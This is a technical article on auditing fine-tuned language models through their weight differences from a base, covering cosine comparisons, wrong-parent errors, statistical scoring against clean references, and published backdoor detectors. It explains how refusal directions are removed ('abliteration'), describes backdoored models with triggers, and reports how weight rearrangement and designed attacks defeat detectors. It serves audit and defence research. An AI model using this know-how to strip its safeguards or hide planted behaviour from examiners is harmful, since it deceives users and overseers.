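### Do RL deltas share less direction than SFT deltas?

Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RL models, one pair trained from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and the other from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In each pair, the cosine between the two models' deltas was close to zero in nearly every layer. Wu and colleagues say that SFT models, by contrast, converge on shared directions, but they don't report a cosine for any pair of SFT models.

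Their evidence for the contrast comes from merging models. Averaging two 7-billion-parameter SFT models produced a model that scored 94.2 percent on GSM8K, above both parents (86.8 and 86.2). Averaging two RL models produced one that scored 82.4 percent, below both parents (87.3 and 90.8) and the base (86.0). Orthogonal deltas alone don't explain a score below the base's, because averaging only halves each model's change from the base.

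Cosines from Qi and colleagues don't support the contrast either. Qi and colleagues compared models trained separately from the same base. Apart from one pair discussed below, the cosines were 0.003 to 0.037 for pairs of RL models, 0.009 to 0.146 for an SFT model with an RL model, and 0.022 for the only pair of SFT models. Their measure covers only the part of each delta that links different singular directions of the base matrix. The two RL adapters that Kshirsagar trained for chess had a cosine of 0.034. Their directions were slightly similar in the first two thirds of the layers and not at all similar in the last third.

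Rounding lowers cosines between small updates, but not enough to explain such values. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for an RL run of 1,000 updates, saving in bf16 would reduce a true cosine of 0.10 to about 0.07.

The signs of the changes provide another check. If two deltas are unrelated, about half of the weights that changed in both models should have moved in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues' counts give this share for two pairs of models.

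| Pair of RL models | Weights changed in both | Of these, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | 11.5% | 49% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | 18.5% | 10% |

If all the changes had the same size, the cosines would be about 0.02 and 0.56. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder seem to share much of their direction, although one is a mathematics model and the other a coding model. A shared earlier training stage would explain this, for instance if DeepCoder's developers had started from DeepScaleR, but Wu and colleagues list the distilled model as the parent of both.

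### How a wrong parent makes fine-tunes look alike

Subtracting the plain base from two developers' fine-tunes of the same instruct model leaves the whole instruct delta in both results. If the instruct delta has relative size c, and the developers' own changes have sizes a and b and are unrelated to it and to each other, the cosine is

c² / √((c² + a²)(c² + b²))

The table uses Wang's measured sizes for the instruct deltas, but the developers' own changes are invented. The sizes in the last row come from Qi and colleagues.

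| Fine-tunes of | Parent wrongly subtracted | c | a and b | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.015 each | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.015 each | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RL only | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.002 each | 0.998 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, RL only | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.192 | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.9996 |

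With the correct parent, the cosine in every row would be zero.

This mistake probably explains the result for the pair left out above. Qi and colleagues report a cosine of 0.982 between the SFT and RL versions of UniReason-Qwen3-14B, and conclude that the choice of algorithm hardly affects the direction when data and compute are matched. They list the already post-trained Qwen3-14B as the parent, but *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the parent of both versions is Qwen3-14B-Base.

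The sizes of the changes fit this explanation. Qi and colleagues measured relative changes of 0.084 for the SFT version and 0.0825 for the RL version. All but one of the other RL and DPO stages in their paper changed the weights by 0.007 or less, and the exception, another Qwen3 model, may have the same problem. If RL hardly moved the weights here either, almost all of the 0.0825 is the difference between Qwen3-14B and its base. The expected cosine is then 0.0825/0.084 = 0.982, which matches the measured value. The SFT stage's own change would be √(0.084² − 0.0825²), or about 0.016, which is ordinary for SFT.

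The two versions also behave too differently for their updates to be nearly identical. Huan and colleagues report that the RL version scores 70.0 percent on IFEval and the SFT version about 42 percent. Neither paper mentions the possible mix-up. Recomputing the deltas from Qwen3-14B-Base would show whether it happened.

The deltas of two fine-tunes can share smaller components even when both are computed from the right parent. Weight decay pulls both fine-tunes towards zero. If it accounts for 0.15 percentage points of a 1.5 percent relative change in each, it adds 0.01 to the cosine, about 40 times the chance level for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the base, as described for uniformly scaled matrices, removes this contribution. The error is larger when the base is in float32 and both fine-tunes are in bf16, because the rounding of the base weights then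 appears in both deltas. For unrelated changes of 0.2 percent, this rounding would produce a cosine of roughly 0.36.

### Testing a claimed recipe

A claimed training recipe implies a direction for the weight delta as well as a size, so an examiner can compare the model's delta with those of other models fine-tuned from the same base.

| Claim on the model card | Delta to compare with | Expected cosine |
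|---|---|---|
| Trained from the plain base | The instruct version's | Usually low. A value such as 0.95 suggests that training started from the instruct version. |
| A new training run | Those of well-known fine-tunes | Clearly below 1. A value near 1 suggests a copied or rescaled delta. |
| RL after SFT | The SFT stage's, with the RL delta measured from the SFT checkpoint | Below 0.01 in the 12 cases that Qi and colleagues studied, and sometimes slightly negative |
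| LoRA on a public dataset | That of the examiner's own run on the same data | 0.07 to 0.36 with different seeds, and much higher between the leading output directions |

High cosines are more informative than low ones because a value near 1 needs a common cause, while a value near zero is normal for two separate training runs and can also come from a different learning rate or seed. A low cosine between a model and the examiner's own run is therefore weak evidence that the model card is false. The evidence is stronger if only one matrix disagrees with the examiner's run, because a different seed or learning rate would normally affect many matrices.

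Few public models are suitable for such comparisons, which require the same parent and well-documented training. Qi and colleagues had eight pairs, only one with two SFT models. Nikolich and colleagues studied only mathematics and attention-only LoRA, although they found the same pattern in a second model, Llama-3.2-3B. No one seems to have published a value for two full SFT runs on the same data with different seeds, which is the number an examiner would need most often.

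Cosines may also be a poor guide to what a model learned. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) reports that cosines between task vectors were generally low and didn't reveal which tasks were related, while comparing the models' output probabilities gave clearer groups.

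## Deciding whether a profile is out of the ordinary

Whether a profile is unusual depends on what the claimed training should have produced. Some examiners know the claim in detail. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the example of a company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a specified base model and then wants to audit the result. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository may have only two lines on a model card. The steps are the same in both cases:

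1. Write down the claimed recipe: immediate parent, training method, modules trained, LoRA rank, amount of data and file format.
2. Predict the profile from the recipe.
3. Collect a reference set of clean derivatives with the same parent and a similar recipe.
4. Compute the same measures for the candidate and the references, using one script.
5. Check the predictions that need no statistics, such as exact zeros, matrix shapes and a limit on rank.
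6. Score the other measurements against the reference set.
7. Look for an explanation of each outlier, starting with the harmless ones.

The prediction has to come before the measurement. A derivative of Llama-3.1-8B has 224 matrices, each with several measures, so anyone who decides what counts as odd after seeing the results will always find something that qualifies.

### Expected signs by type of training

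The table assumes that both files are in bf16 and that the parent is the right one. Entries marked † are based on one study, those marked ‡ are based on one model family, and those marked § follow from the method or a calculation.

| Training | Relative change | Changed fraction | Rank of the delta | Untouched tensors | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFT | 0.6–16%† | 81–99%, in rare cases 40% | High, with a few strong directions† | Almost none† | Rows for tokens in the training text change§ |
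| LoRA, merged | No typical value | 84% for a relative change of 1.5%, 0.2% for one of 0.1%§ | At most r directions above rounding noise§ | All untargeted ones§ | Identical unless trained separately§ |
| DPO or on-policy RL | 0.7% or less† | Usually 8–64% | Exact rank nearly full | Some normalisation vectors (studies disagree) | Little change in RL (studies disagree) |
| Continued pretraining | From about 6%§ to 70–97%‡ | Nearly all§ | High† | None, unless frozen§ | Large changes, new rows for added tokens, or no change if frozen |

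A combination of entries is more informative than any single entry. For example, a relative change of 5 percent with only 10 percent of the weights changed fits none of the rows, but the merging method DARE produces this combination when it deletes nine tenths of a light SFT delta.

The ranges are too wide to serve as cut-offs. Wang used relative change to decide which layers two models could share in memory, and had to set different limits for different models, from 0.05 to 0.20.

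### Building a reference set

The reference models should match the candidate first in immediate parent, then in training method and targeted modules, and then in the amount and type of data. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) is a useful starting point because it lists 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family and labels each one as fine-tuned, merged or other. But the instruct version has the most relatives in that family, so the list needs sorting by immediate parent. The labels also don't show whether a model is clean.

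An examiner can be sure how a model was trained only if they trained it themselves. However, models trained by one examiner share the same software and habits, so they vary less than models from different developers. It is safest to compare a profile against both kinds.

References from the same base are necessary because the base shapes every delta. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly a fine-tune's delta acts on each token in the vocabulary. The measurements for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78. Someone who looked at only one of them would probably have mistaken much of this shared pattern for something the model had learned.

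Khilar used five clean fine-tunes and a sixth as a separate reference. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, found that four to eight references for each kind of training gave results close to those from 16. In each study a single team trained all the references, and Khilar's models had at most 0.5 billion parameters, so a reference set built from public models probably needs to include more models.

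The normal spread also differs between bases. Khilar compared the size of each clean model's changes with the median for the same part of the network:

| Base | Lowest and highest ratio to the median |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.96–1.05 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.85–1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60–1.27 |

A change 25 percent above the median would be far outside the range for SmolLM2 and within it for Qwen.

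### Scoring each matrix

Differences in learning rate can make a clean model look suspicious. One of Khilar's tests falsely flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate. Neither was flagged once Khilar rescaled every model's deltas to the typical size for each part of the network. Rescaling each part separately would erase the differences that a profile of sizes is meant to show, so it is better to divide the whole profile by one number, the model's median relative change. The median can then be checked against the references.

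Let x be a matrix's relative change after this division. Its score is

(log x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where M is the median of log x for the same module and layer in the reference models, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those values from M. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. The logarithm treats a doubling and a halving as equally large.

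The median and MAD are better than the mean and standard deviation because one bad reference hardly affects them. Suppose five references have x values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, the last because it was compared with the wrong parent, and the candidate has 2.0. Leaving out the logarithm for simplicity, the mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.34, so the candidate scores only 0.3. With the median of 1.0 and the MAD of 0.1, multiplied by the usual 1.4826, it scores 6.7.

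In a small reference set, the values can lie close together by chance, which makes the MAD tiny and the score very large. Khilar had the same problem with standard deviations and raised any below the 20th percentile to that value, which also works for the MAD.

With too few references, one can instead compare each matrix with the same module in neighbouring layers of the candidate. This works for detecting sudden jumps in the middle of the network. It is less reliable in the first and last layers, which often differ from the rest, and it can't show that a module is unusual across all layers.

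### How many flags a clean model produces

If scores were normal and independent, a clean matrix would score beyond 3 in either direction 0.27 percent of the time. For 224 matrices, the chance of at least one such score is

1 − 0.9973²²⁴ = 45 percent

With five measures for each matrix, the chance rises to 95 percent. To keep it at 5 percent, the cut-off would have to be 3.7 with one measure per matrix and 4.1 with five.

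Small reference sets make the problem worse because they give only rough estimates of the typical value and the spread. Even with normally distributed data, about four of a clean model's 224 matrices would score beyond 3 if the mean and standard deviation came from ten references, and about twelve would if they came from five.

The matrices in one model aren't independent. They share a learning rate, a dataset and a number of steps, and each layer's inputs depend on the layers before it. False alarms therefore tend to come in groups, with none in most clean models and dozens in a few. The stricter cut-offs still work when scores are related, but they assume that scores follow the bell curve even far from its centre, and a handful of reference models is too few to check that.

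A ranking avoids both assumptions. The examiner scores every model, including the candidate, against all the others and records each model's highest score. If the candidate is another clean model of the same kind, it is as likely as any other to rank first. With n references, its chance of ranking first is 1/(n + 1), which is 9 percent for 10 references, 5 percent for 19 and 1 percent for 99. Khilar uses a related method, Westfall–Young, which recalculates the highest score for each pair of clean models.

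### How often a flag is right

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is tampered with, and that a test flags 90 percent of tampered models and 5 percent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models:

| | Tampered | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags (1.8 percent) are correct. If the examiner had reason to think that 1 in 10 such models was tampered with, the examiner could expect about 67 percent of the same test's flags to be correct. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, recommends treating a flag as a reason to review a model, not to reject it.

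### Innocent explanations

| Explanation | What it leaves in the profile | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parent | Unexpectedly large changes almost everywhere | Subtract other candidate parents and look for the smallest delta |
| Merged models | A delta that resembles several public ones | Fit it as a weighted sum of those deltas |
| Partial freezing | Exact zeros that follow the boundaries of layers or modules | Look for the training configuration or ask the developer |
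| Refusal removal | Rank-one changes in many matrices, often with the same output direction | Compare how the two models represent harmful requests |
| Knowledge edit | Unexpected changes in one to six MLP matrices | Test the model with and without the edit |

Pruning, which sets weights to zero, and quantization can also produce odd profiles. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme, warns that both can imitate or hide the signs of a backdoor. Counting the zeros and the distinct values in the derivative's own weights usually reveals pruning and quantization.

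**Wrong parents and merges.** *modelDNA* (2026) cites a figure that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. The paper describes a tool that checks a model's ancestry from a sample of its weights. For a merged model, the tool can also estimate how much each source model contributed.

Comparing a model with the wrong parent can also make a real edit less visible, and could hide a weak one entirely. Hurtado subtracted the true parent's weights from those of a Qwen3 instruct model whose refusals had been removed, and found nearly all the energy of the change in one direction per matrix. When Hurtado subtracted the pretrained base instead, that share fell to 77 percent, because the difference also included the changes from ordinary instruction training.

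**Refusal removal.** Many people openly publish models that no longer refuse requests, often with the label "uncensored" or "abliterated". The usual method is a direct edit without any training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) finds a direction r, of length one, in the model's main vector that is linked to refusing. It then removes that direction from every matrix that writes to the main vector, including the embedding:

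W′ = W − r rᵀW

The delta is −r(rᵀW), which has rank one and the same output direction in every edited matrix. If a matrix's energy is spread evenly over 4,096 output directions, removing one of them is a relative change of 1/√4,096, or 1.6 percent. This is close to the 1.5 percent that Wang measured for Qwen2.5-7B's instruct version, so the size of the change looks ordinary, and the edit can be recognized only by its low rank and shared output direction. Newer variants remove several directions or use a different one in each layer.

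Other low-rank edits can look similar, including edits that make a model refuse more. To tell them apart, the examiner has to run both models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compares the refusal directions extracted from each layer of the base and edited models. The shift can be modest. In one edited Gemma model, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions stayed at or above 0.70. If the model card doesn't mention the edit, the uploader has left out something users need to know, whatever the reason for it.

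Some knowledge-editing methods correct a single fact by changing a few weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that ROME, one of the best known, makes a rank-one change to the down projection of one preset layer, by default layer 6 in GPT-J. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit change five matrices and MEND changes six. Youssef and colleagues could spot a ROME edit in GPT models without the original weights, because the edit made the rows of the changed matrix much more alike, but this didn't work for Llama 3. With the original weights, the examiner can decompose the delta directly.

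### A worked case

Suppose a model card describes a customer service assistant trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 dialogues. The developer used LoRA with rank 16 on all seven modules and merged the adapter into a bf16 file. The examiner has 19 clean LoRA fine-tunes of the same parent. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, output head and 65 normalisation vectors | Identical to the parent's | Identical |
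| Attention and MLP matrices | All 224 changed | All 224 changed |
| Directions above rounding noise | At most 16 per matrix | 16 in 223 matrices, 17 in one |
| Relative change | Similar across layers, as in the references | Median 0.4%, but 1.6% in the down projection of layer 9 |

Three matrices score above 3. Two of them, at 3.2 and 3.4, are unremarkable because several clean references have scores that high. The third, the down projection of layer 9, has a relative change 4 times the model's median. In the references, the typical ratio for this matrix is 1.0, with a MAD of 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, so its score is log 4 / (1.4826 × 0.08) = 11.7. The highest score in any reference is 5.8, so the candidate ranks first of 20, which would happen to a clean model 5 percent of the time.

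That alone would be modest evidence, but this is also the matrix with 17 directions. Its strongest singular value is 1.48, the next 16 lie between 0.03 and 0.2, and rounding noise produces values only up to about 0.004. Removing the strongest direction leaves a relative change of 0.4 percent and 16 directions, like the neighbouring layers. The simplest explanation is the claimed LoRA run plus a separate rank-one change.

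A knowledge edit fits this profile well, and most of the innocent explanations don't. A wrong parent would probably have changed the embedding and many other matrices, and refusal removal would normally affect the output and down projections of many layers. LoRA software lets a trainer choose a higher rank for one matrix, but that wouldn't explain a direction seven times as strong as any other.

The examiner can now make a second copy of the model without the extra direction and give both copies the same prompts. To choose the prompts, the examiner runs the parent on a large collection of text and picks the passages that produce the strongest inputs along the edit's input direction. Seeing which tokens the edit makes more likely also helps. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated weight differences into ranked lists of tokens. Their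 best method put a word naming the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

If the two copies answer differently only when asked who runs the company, the developer probably corrected an outdated fact. If their answers differ after a phrase that no customer would type, the examiner has found a specific behaviour to report. If no difference appears, the examiner should conclude that the model contains an undisclosed change of unknown purpose.

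### What a matching profile doesn't prove

A profile that matches the developer's description of the training method is evidence for that description. It is much weaker evidence about the content of the training data, because an ordinary method can also be used to train harmful behaviour.

Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same harmful requests, once with answers that complied and once with refusals, and kept everything else identical. Given one model of each kind, you could pick out the harmful one from the size of the delta about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In their other comparisons of harmful and harmless training, the figure was between 64 and 71 percent. *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes the same limitation for activations, where a large difference can come from safety training as well as from poisoned data.

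The reference set also limits what a comparison can find. Bao and colleagues trained backdoored models that gave toxic answers to at least 99.7 percent of prompts containing a trigger word and at most 0.5 percent of ordinary prompts. Their method compares the direction of a model's delta with those of known harmful and harmless fine-tunes. When none of the known fine-tunes had a backdoor, the method ranked a backdoored model above a clean one in only 23 percent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Adding examples of the same backdoor raised this to 72 percent. Someone who knows which measures an examiner will use can also sometimes train or rearrange a model so that its profile looks ordinary.

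## How well detectors based on weight differences work

Researchers have tested weight differences mainly as a way to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. The published detectors did well in small experiments, but their success rates measure different things and can't be compared directly.

| | Base models | Altered checkpoints | Clean checkpoints | What counts as success | What the method needs |
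|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Watch the Weights* | Llama 2 7B | 55 | None | Flagging an input that contains the trigger | The base, about 50,000 ordinary conversations, and running the derivative |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 12 | 6 | Ranking a word that describes the backdoor near the top | The base |
| Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | 14, plus others designed to evade the method | 6 | Ranking part of the trigger first | The base and about five clean fine-tunes of it |

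### Monitoring a model while it runs

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions of the delta to monitor a model in use:

1. In every layer, subtract the base's attention output projection and MLP down projection from the derivative's. The outputs of these two matrices go straight into the layer's main vector.
2. Decompose each delta and keep its 20 strongest output directions.
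3. Run the derivative on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the layer's activations.
4. Flag a new input if the cosine for any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01.

False alarms become rarer as more ordinary conversations are used to set the monitor's ranges. If n conversations arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For Llama 2 7B, the monitor covered 40 directions in each of 29 layers, with separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens. The ranges came from about 45,000 conversations, which puts the limit at about 10 percent. The measured rates were below 1 percent, probably because many directions reach new extremes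 on the same conversations.

| Training of the backdoored models | Checkpoints | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 4 | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, any one of three triggers | 1 | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full SFT, two kinds of trigger | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full SFT, either of two triggers | 15 | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
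| RL (PPO) | 5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The paper gives the detection rate as 93 to 100 percent across all its setups, which overlooks the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan think this model did worse because two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the training with invented words, the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67 to 70 percent. (The new model sometimes gave incoherent answers, which may have affected the result.)

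The 45 fully fine-tuned checkpoints come from nine training runs, saved at five points each. The backdoors began to work at roughly step 250, so the 18 checkpoints from steps 100 and 200 had no working backdoor. For two of the three designs, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. It therefore seems to detect an unusual string that appeared often in training, whether or not that string changes the model's behaviour. Half of the training examples contained a trigger, a much larger share than one would expect in a large fine-tune with a few poisoned examples.

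The detection rate also depends on how the researchers trained their test models. Zhong and Raghunathan initially trained the fully fine-tuned models on a smaller, less consistent dataset, which made the models' answers incoherent. With these models, the monitor flagged only 56 and 73 percent of triggered inputs for two of the three designs, even by the end of the answer.

All the false alarm rates give the share of ordinary prompts flagged, not the share of clean models flagged. At a rate of 0.5 percent, 5,000 ordinary prompts would produce about 25 flags, and a clean fine-tune might well produce just as many. Someone would have to read the flagged prompts to decide whether they had anything suspicious in common. The monitor also can't reveal a backdoor unless someone enters the trigger.

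The same method can detect some other alterations. Three developers had modified models to remove knowledge or harmful abilities, and the monitor flagged 91, 36 and 95 percent of questions on the removed subjects.

### What the base checkpoint adds

Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test on the five PPO models, decomposing each fine-tuned model's weights instead of their difference from the base model's. They also ignored the most extreme values in the ordinary conversations, which made the monitor more sensitive.

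| Model | Triggered prompts flagged, with subtraction | Without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms | Under 1% | About 10% |

Flagging one prompt in ten at random would catch about 10 percent of the triggered prompts. Without the base model, the monitor caught a smaller share than that on two of the five models, but on the fourth it had caught 43 percent by the end of the answer.

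This is probably because pretraining determines most of the strongest directions in a model's weights. In the earlier LoRA example, the largest singular value of a random base matrix was about eight times the strength of each trained direction. The top 20 directions of the derivative would then mostly reflect the base. A backdoor can still show up if it pushes the activations unusually far along one of those directions, which may be what happened in the second and fifth models.

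The monitor is far more reliable when it has the base model, which may not need to be the immediate parent. For these five models, Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the pretrained Llama 2, so each delta also contained the changes from ordinary safety training. In the fifth model, they highlight a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. This direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so checking only the first few would have missed it. Five models with the same base are too few to estimate from them how often a more distant ancestor would work.

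### Translating directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues start from the same two matrices but translate the directions of their deltas into words, so nobody has to guess the trigger or run the derivative. For an output direction u, each token's score is its entry in

W_U · norm(Ju)

where W_U is the base's output head, norm is its final normalisation, and J is a matrix that approximates how the later layers transform u. Leaving J out treats the direction as if it reached the output unchanged. The best version estimates J on ordinary text for eight groups of similar activations and combines the results, giving more weight to the groups that produce more meaningful words.

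Petrowitsch and colleagues trained six backdoored models, a second version of each that leaves less trace on ordinary text, and a control for each. The controls were trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For the best version, the table gives the highest rank of any target word among 72,558 tokens. The table omits the second versions.

| Hidden behaviour | Target words | Backdoored model | Control |
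|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a hostile sentence | 1 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 5 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 5 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises one public figure | 12 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 15 | 7 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 2 |

In the first four rows, the method separates the backdoored model from its control. In the last two, the target words express refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and they also rank high in the controls, which were trained on refusals too. The best of 15 randomly placed words would rank around 4,500th on average, so a rank of 44 isn't due to chance. Their high ranks show that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but in the LoRA case they don't show whether it has a backdoor.

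Petrowitsch and colleagues say this ranking is not a detector, because they chose the target words knowing what each backdoor did. An examiner who didn't know the backdoor would have to notice the target word in the list. That would have been easy for the second model in the table, whose top ten entries were "whale" followed by short words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s". But a harmless fine-tune on marine biology would probably give a similar list.

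The researchers also compared the two models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text. This worked as well as the weight-based method in three of the six cases, ranking a target word first or second. In the versions that left less trace on such text, no target word ranked above 274th, while the weight-based method always put one in the top four.

Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training examples, and each model came from a single training run. In a large fine-tune with few poisoned examples, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate training.

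### Finding the trigger itself

Khilar's method looks for the trigger using only the suspect model's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, it takes the vector the token produces in the early layers of the base model and measures how strongly the delta responds to it. It then compares this response with the responses from clean fine-tunes, because the base model causes much of the response. After discarding punctuation and short fragments, the method returns the token with the most unusual score.

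Khilar set the rules in writing before creating the test backdoors. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top token was part of the trigger. For SmolLM2-360M, that token was chosen from 49,152. Some training sets also contained a decoy, a phrase that shared some of the trigger's wording but had no hidden behaviour attached. Naming the decoy counted as a failure.

After Khilar rescaled the deltas, the method flagged none of the six clean models. With so few models, though, a method that wrongly flags 39 percent of clean models would still flag none of the six about 5 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 81 percent.

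Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a related way of finding triggers. Their method examines what the query, key, value, gate and up projections have learned to respond to, and runs the derivative on every token. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but also in the top three in the matching controls, a problem that clean models trained on other data can't reveal. A high rank therefore showed only that the phrase mattered in training. To learn whether the phrase switches on a hidden behaviour, an examiner has to enter it and compare the answers with the base model's.

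Khilar's method recovered no triggers from some models built to defeat it (0 of 16 in one test and 0 of 8 in another). In the second test, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but another token had a higher overall score. If an attacker may have known the method, failing to find a trigger is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

Weights can also contain traces of a trigger without causing the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97 percent of triggered prompts. Removing a suspicious direction, as in the worked case above, therefore does not guarantee a clean model.

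### Results on larger models

The broadest assessment comes from TrojAI, a US government programme. Starting in 2020, research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that analysing weights is fast and works best on smaller models when clean reference models are available, but is much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

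Khilar describes a similar decline in earlier detectors for LoRA adapters. Given one poisoned and one clean adapter, they picked the poisoned one every time for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 65 percent of the time for models with 7 billion. Such classifiers also need many labelled examples, and one used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

*Watch the Weights* worked well on models with 7 billion parameters, so weight differences in models that size can still contain useful directions. But its method used activations as well as weights. Tests that used only weights succeeded at describing the behaviour in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and at naming the trigger only in models below 1 billion.

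The TrojAI teams also found trigger-like weaknesses that nobody had planted. These can arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, so a working trigger does not prove that someone tampered with the model.

### Whether size alone is enough

The three detectors in the first table all depend on the directions of a delta. These directions show which inputs the change responds to and what it adds to the output, while the delta's size measures only how much the matrix changed.

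None of the three papers measures how many altered and clean models a detector would flag using only the norms of the weight differences, with one value per layer and module. Bao and colleagues came close with their size comparison, but they were testing what the training data contained, and they used a single number for the whole model, which can't show whether one matrix stands out.

Other tests have used size in a narrower way:

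| What the test measures | Result |
|---|---|
| How far each token's embedding moved, in BERT (an earlier study that Khilar describes) | Trigger words scored 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1 |
| The same without BERT's correction for word frequency, in five fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B models (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The best trigger word ranked between 40th and 8,106th, and ranked higher in the control in four of five cases |
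| How far each prompt's activations moved from the base's, in the five PPO models (*Watch the Weights*) | The test flagged 12 to 97 percent of harmful prompts with the trigger, and 39 to 85 percent of those without it |

In the third PPO model (last row), the test flagged 72 percent of harmful prompts without the trigger but only 12 percent of those with it. Safety training had changed the model's reaction to harmful prompts more than the backdoor had. The total size of the change can mislead because it combines both effects, but measuring separate directions can distinguish them.

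A size profile can still reveal when these detectors won't work. When Petrowitsch and colleagues rearranged and rescaled weights in both the attention and MLP blocks of the whale model, without changing what it computes, the highest-ranked target word fell from 1st to 101st. A profile would show an enormous change in the affected matrices. In another version, the output and down projections were identical to the base's, and the highest-ranked target word fell to 261st. A profile would show exact zeros for those projections. Comparing the output probabilities still ranked a whale word first in both cases.

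Size can also help in choosing which matrices to examine first, but it shouldn't be used to rule any out. Khilar tried several rules that used the size of a model's changes to choose where to look, and attacks that took little effort defeated them. It is safer to decompose the delta of every matrix, including those whose relative change looks ordinary.
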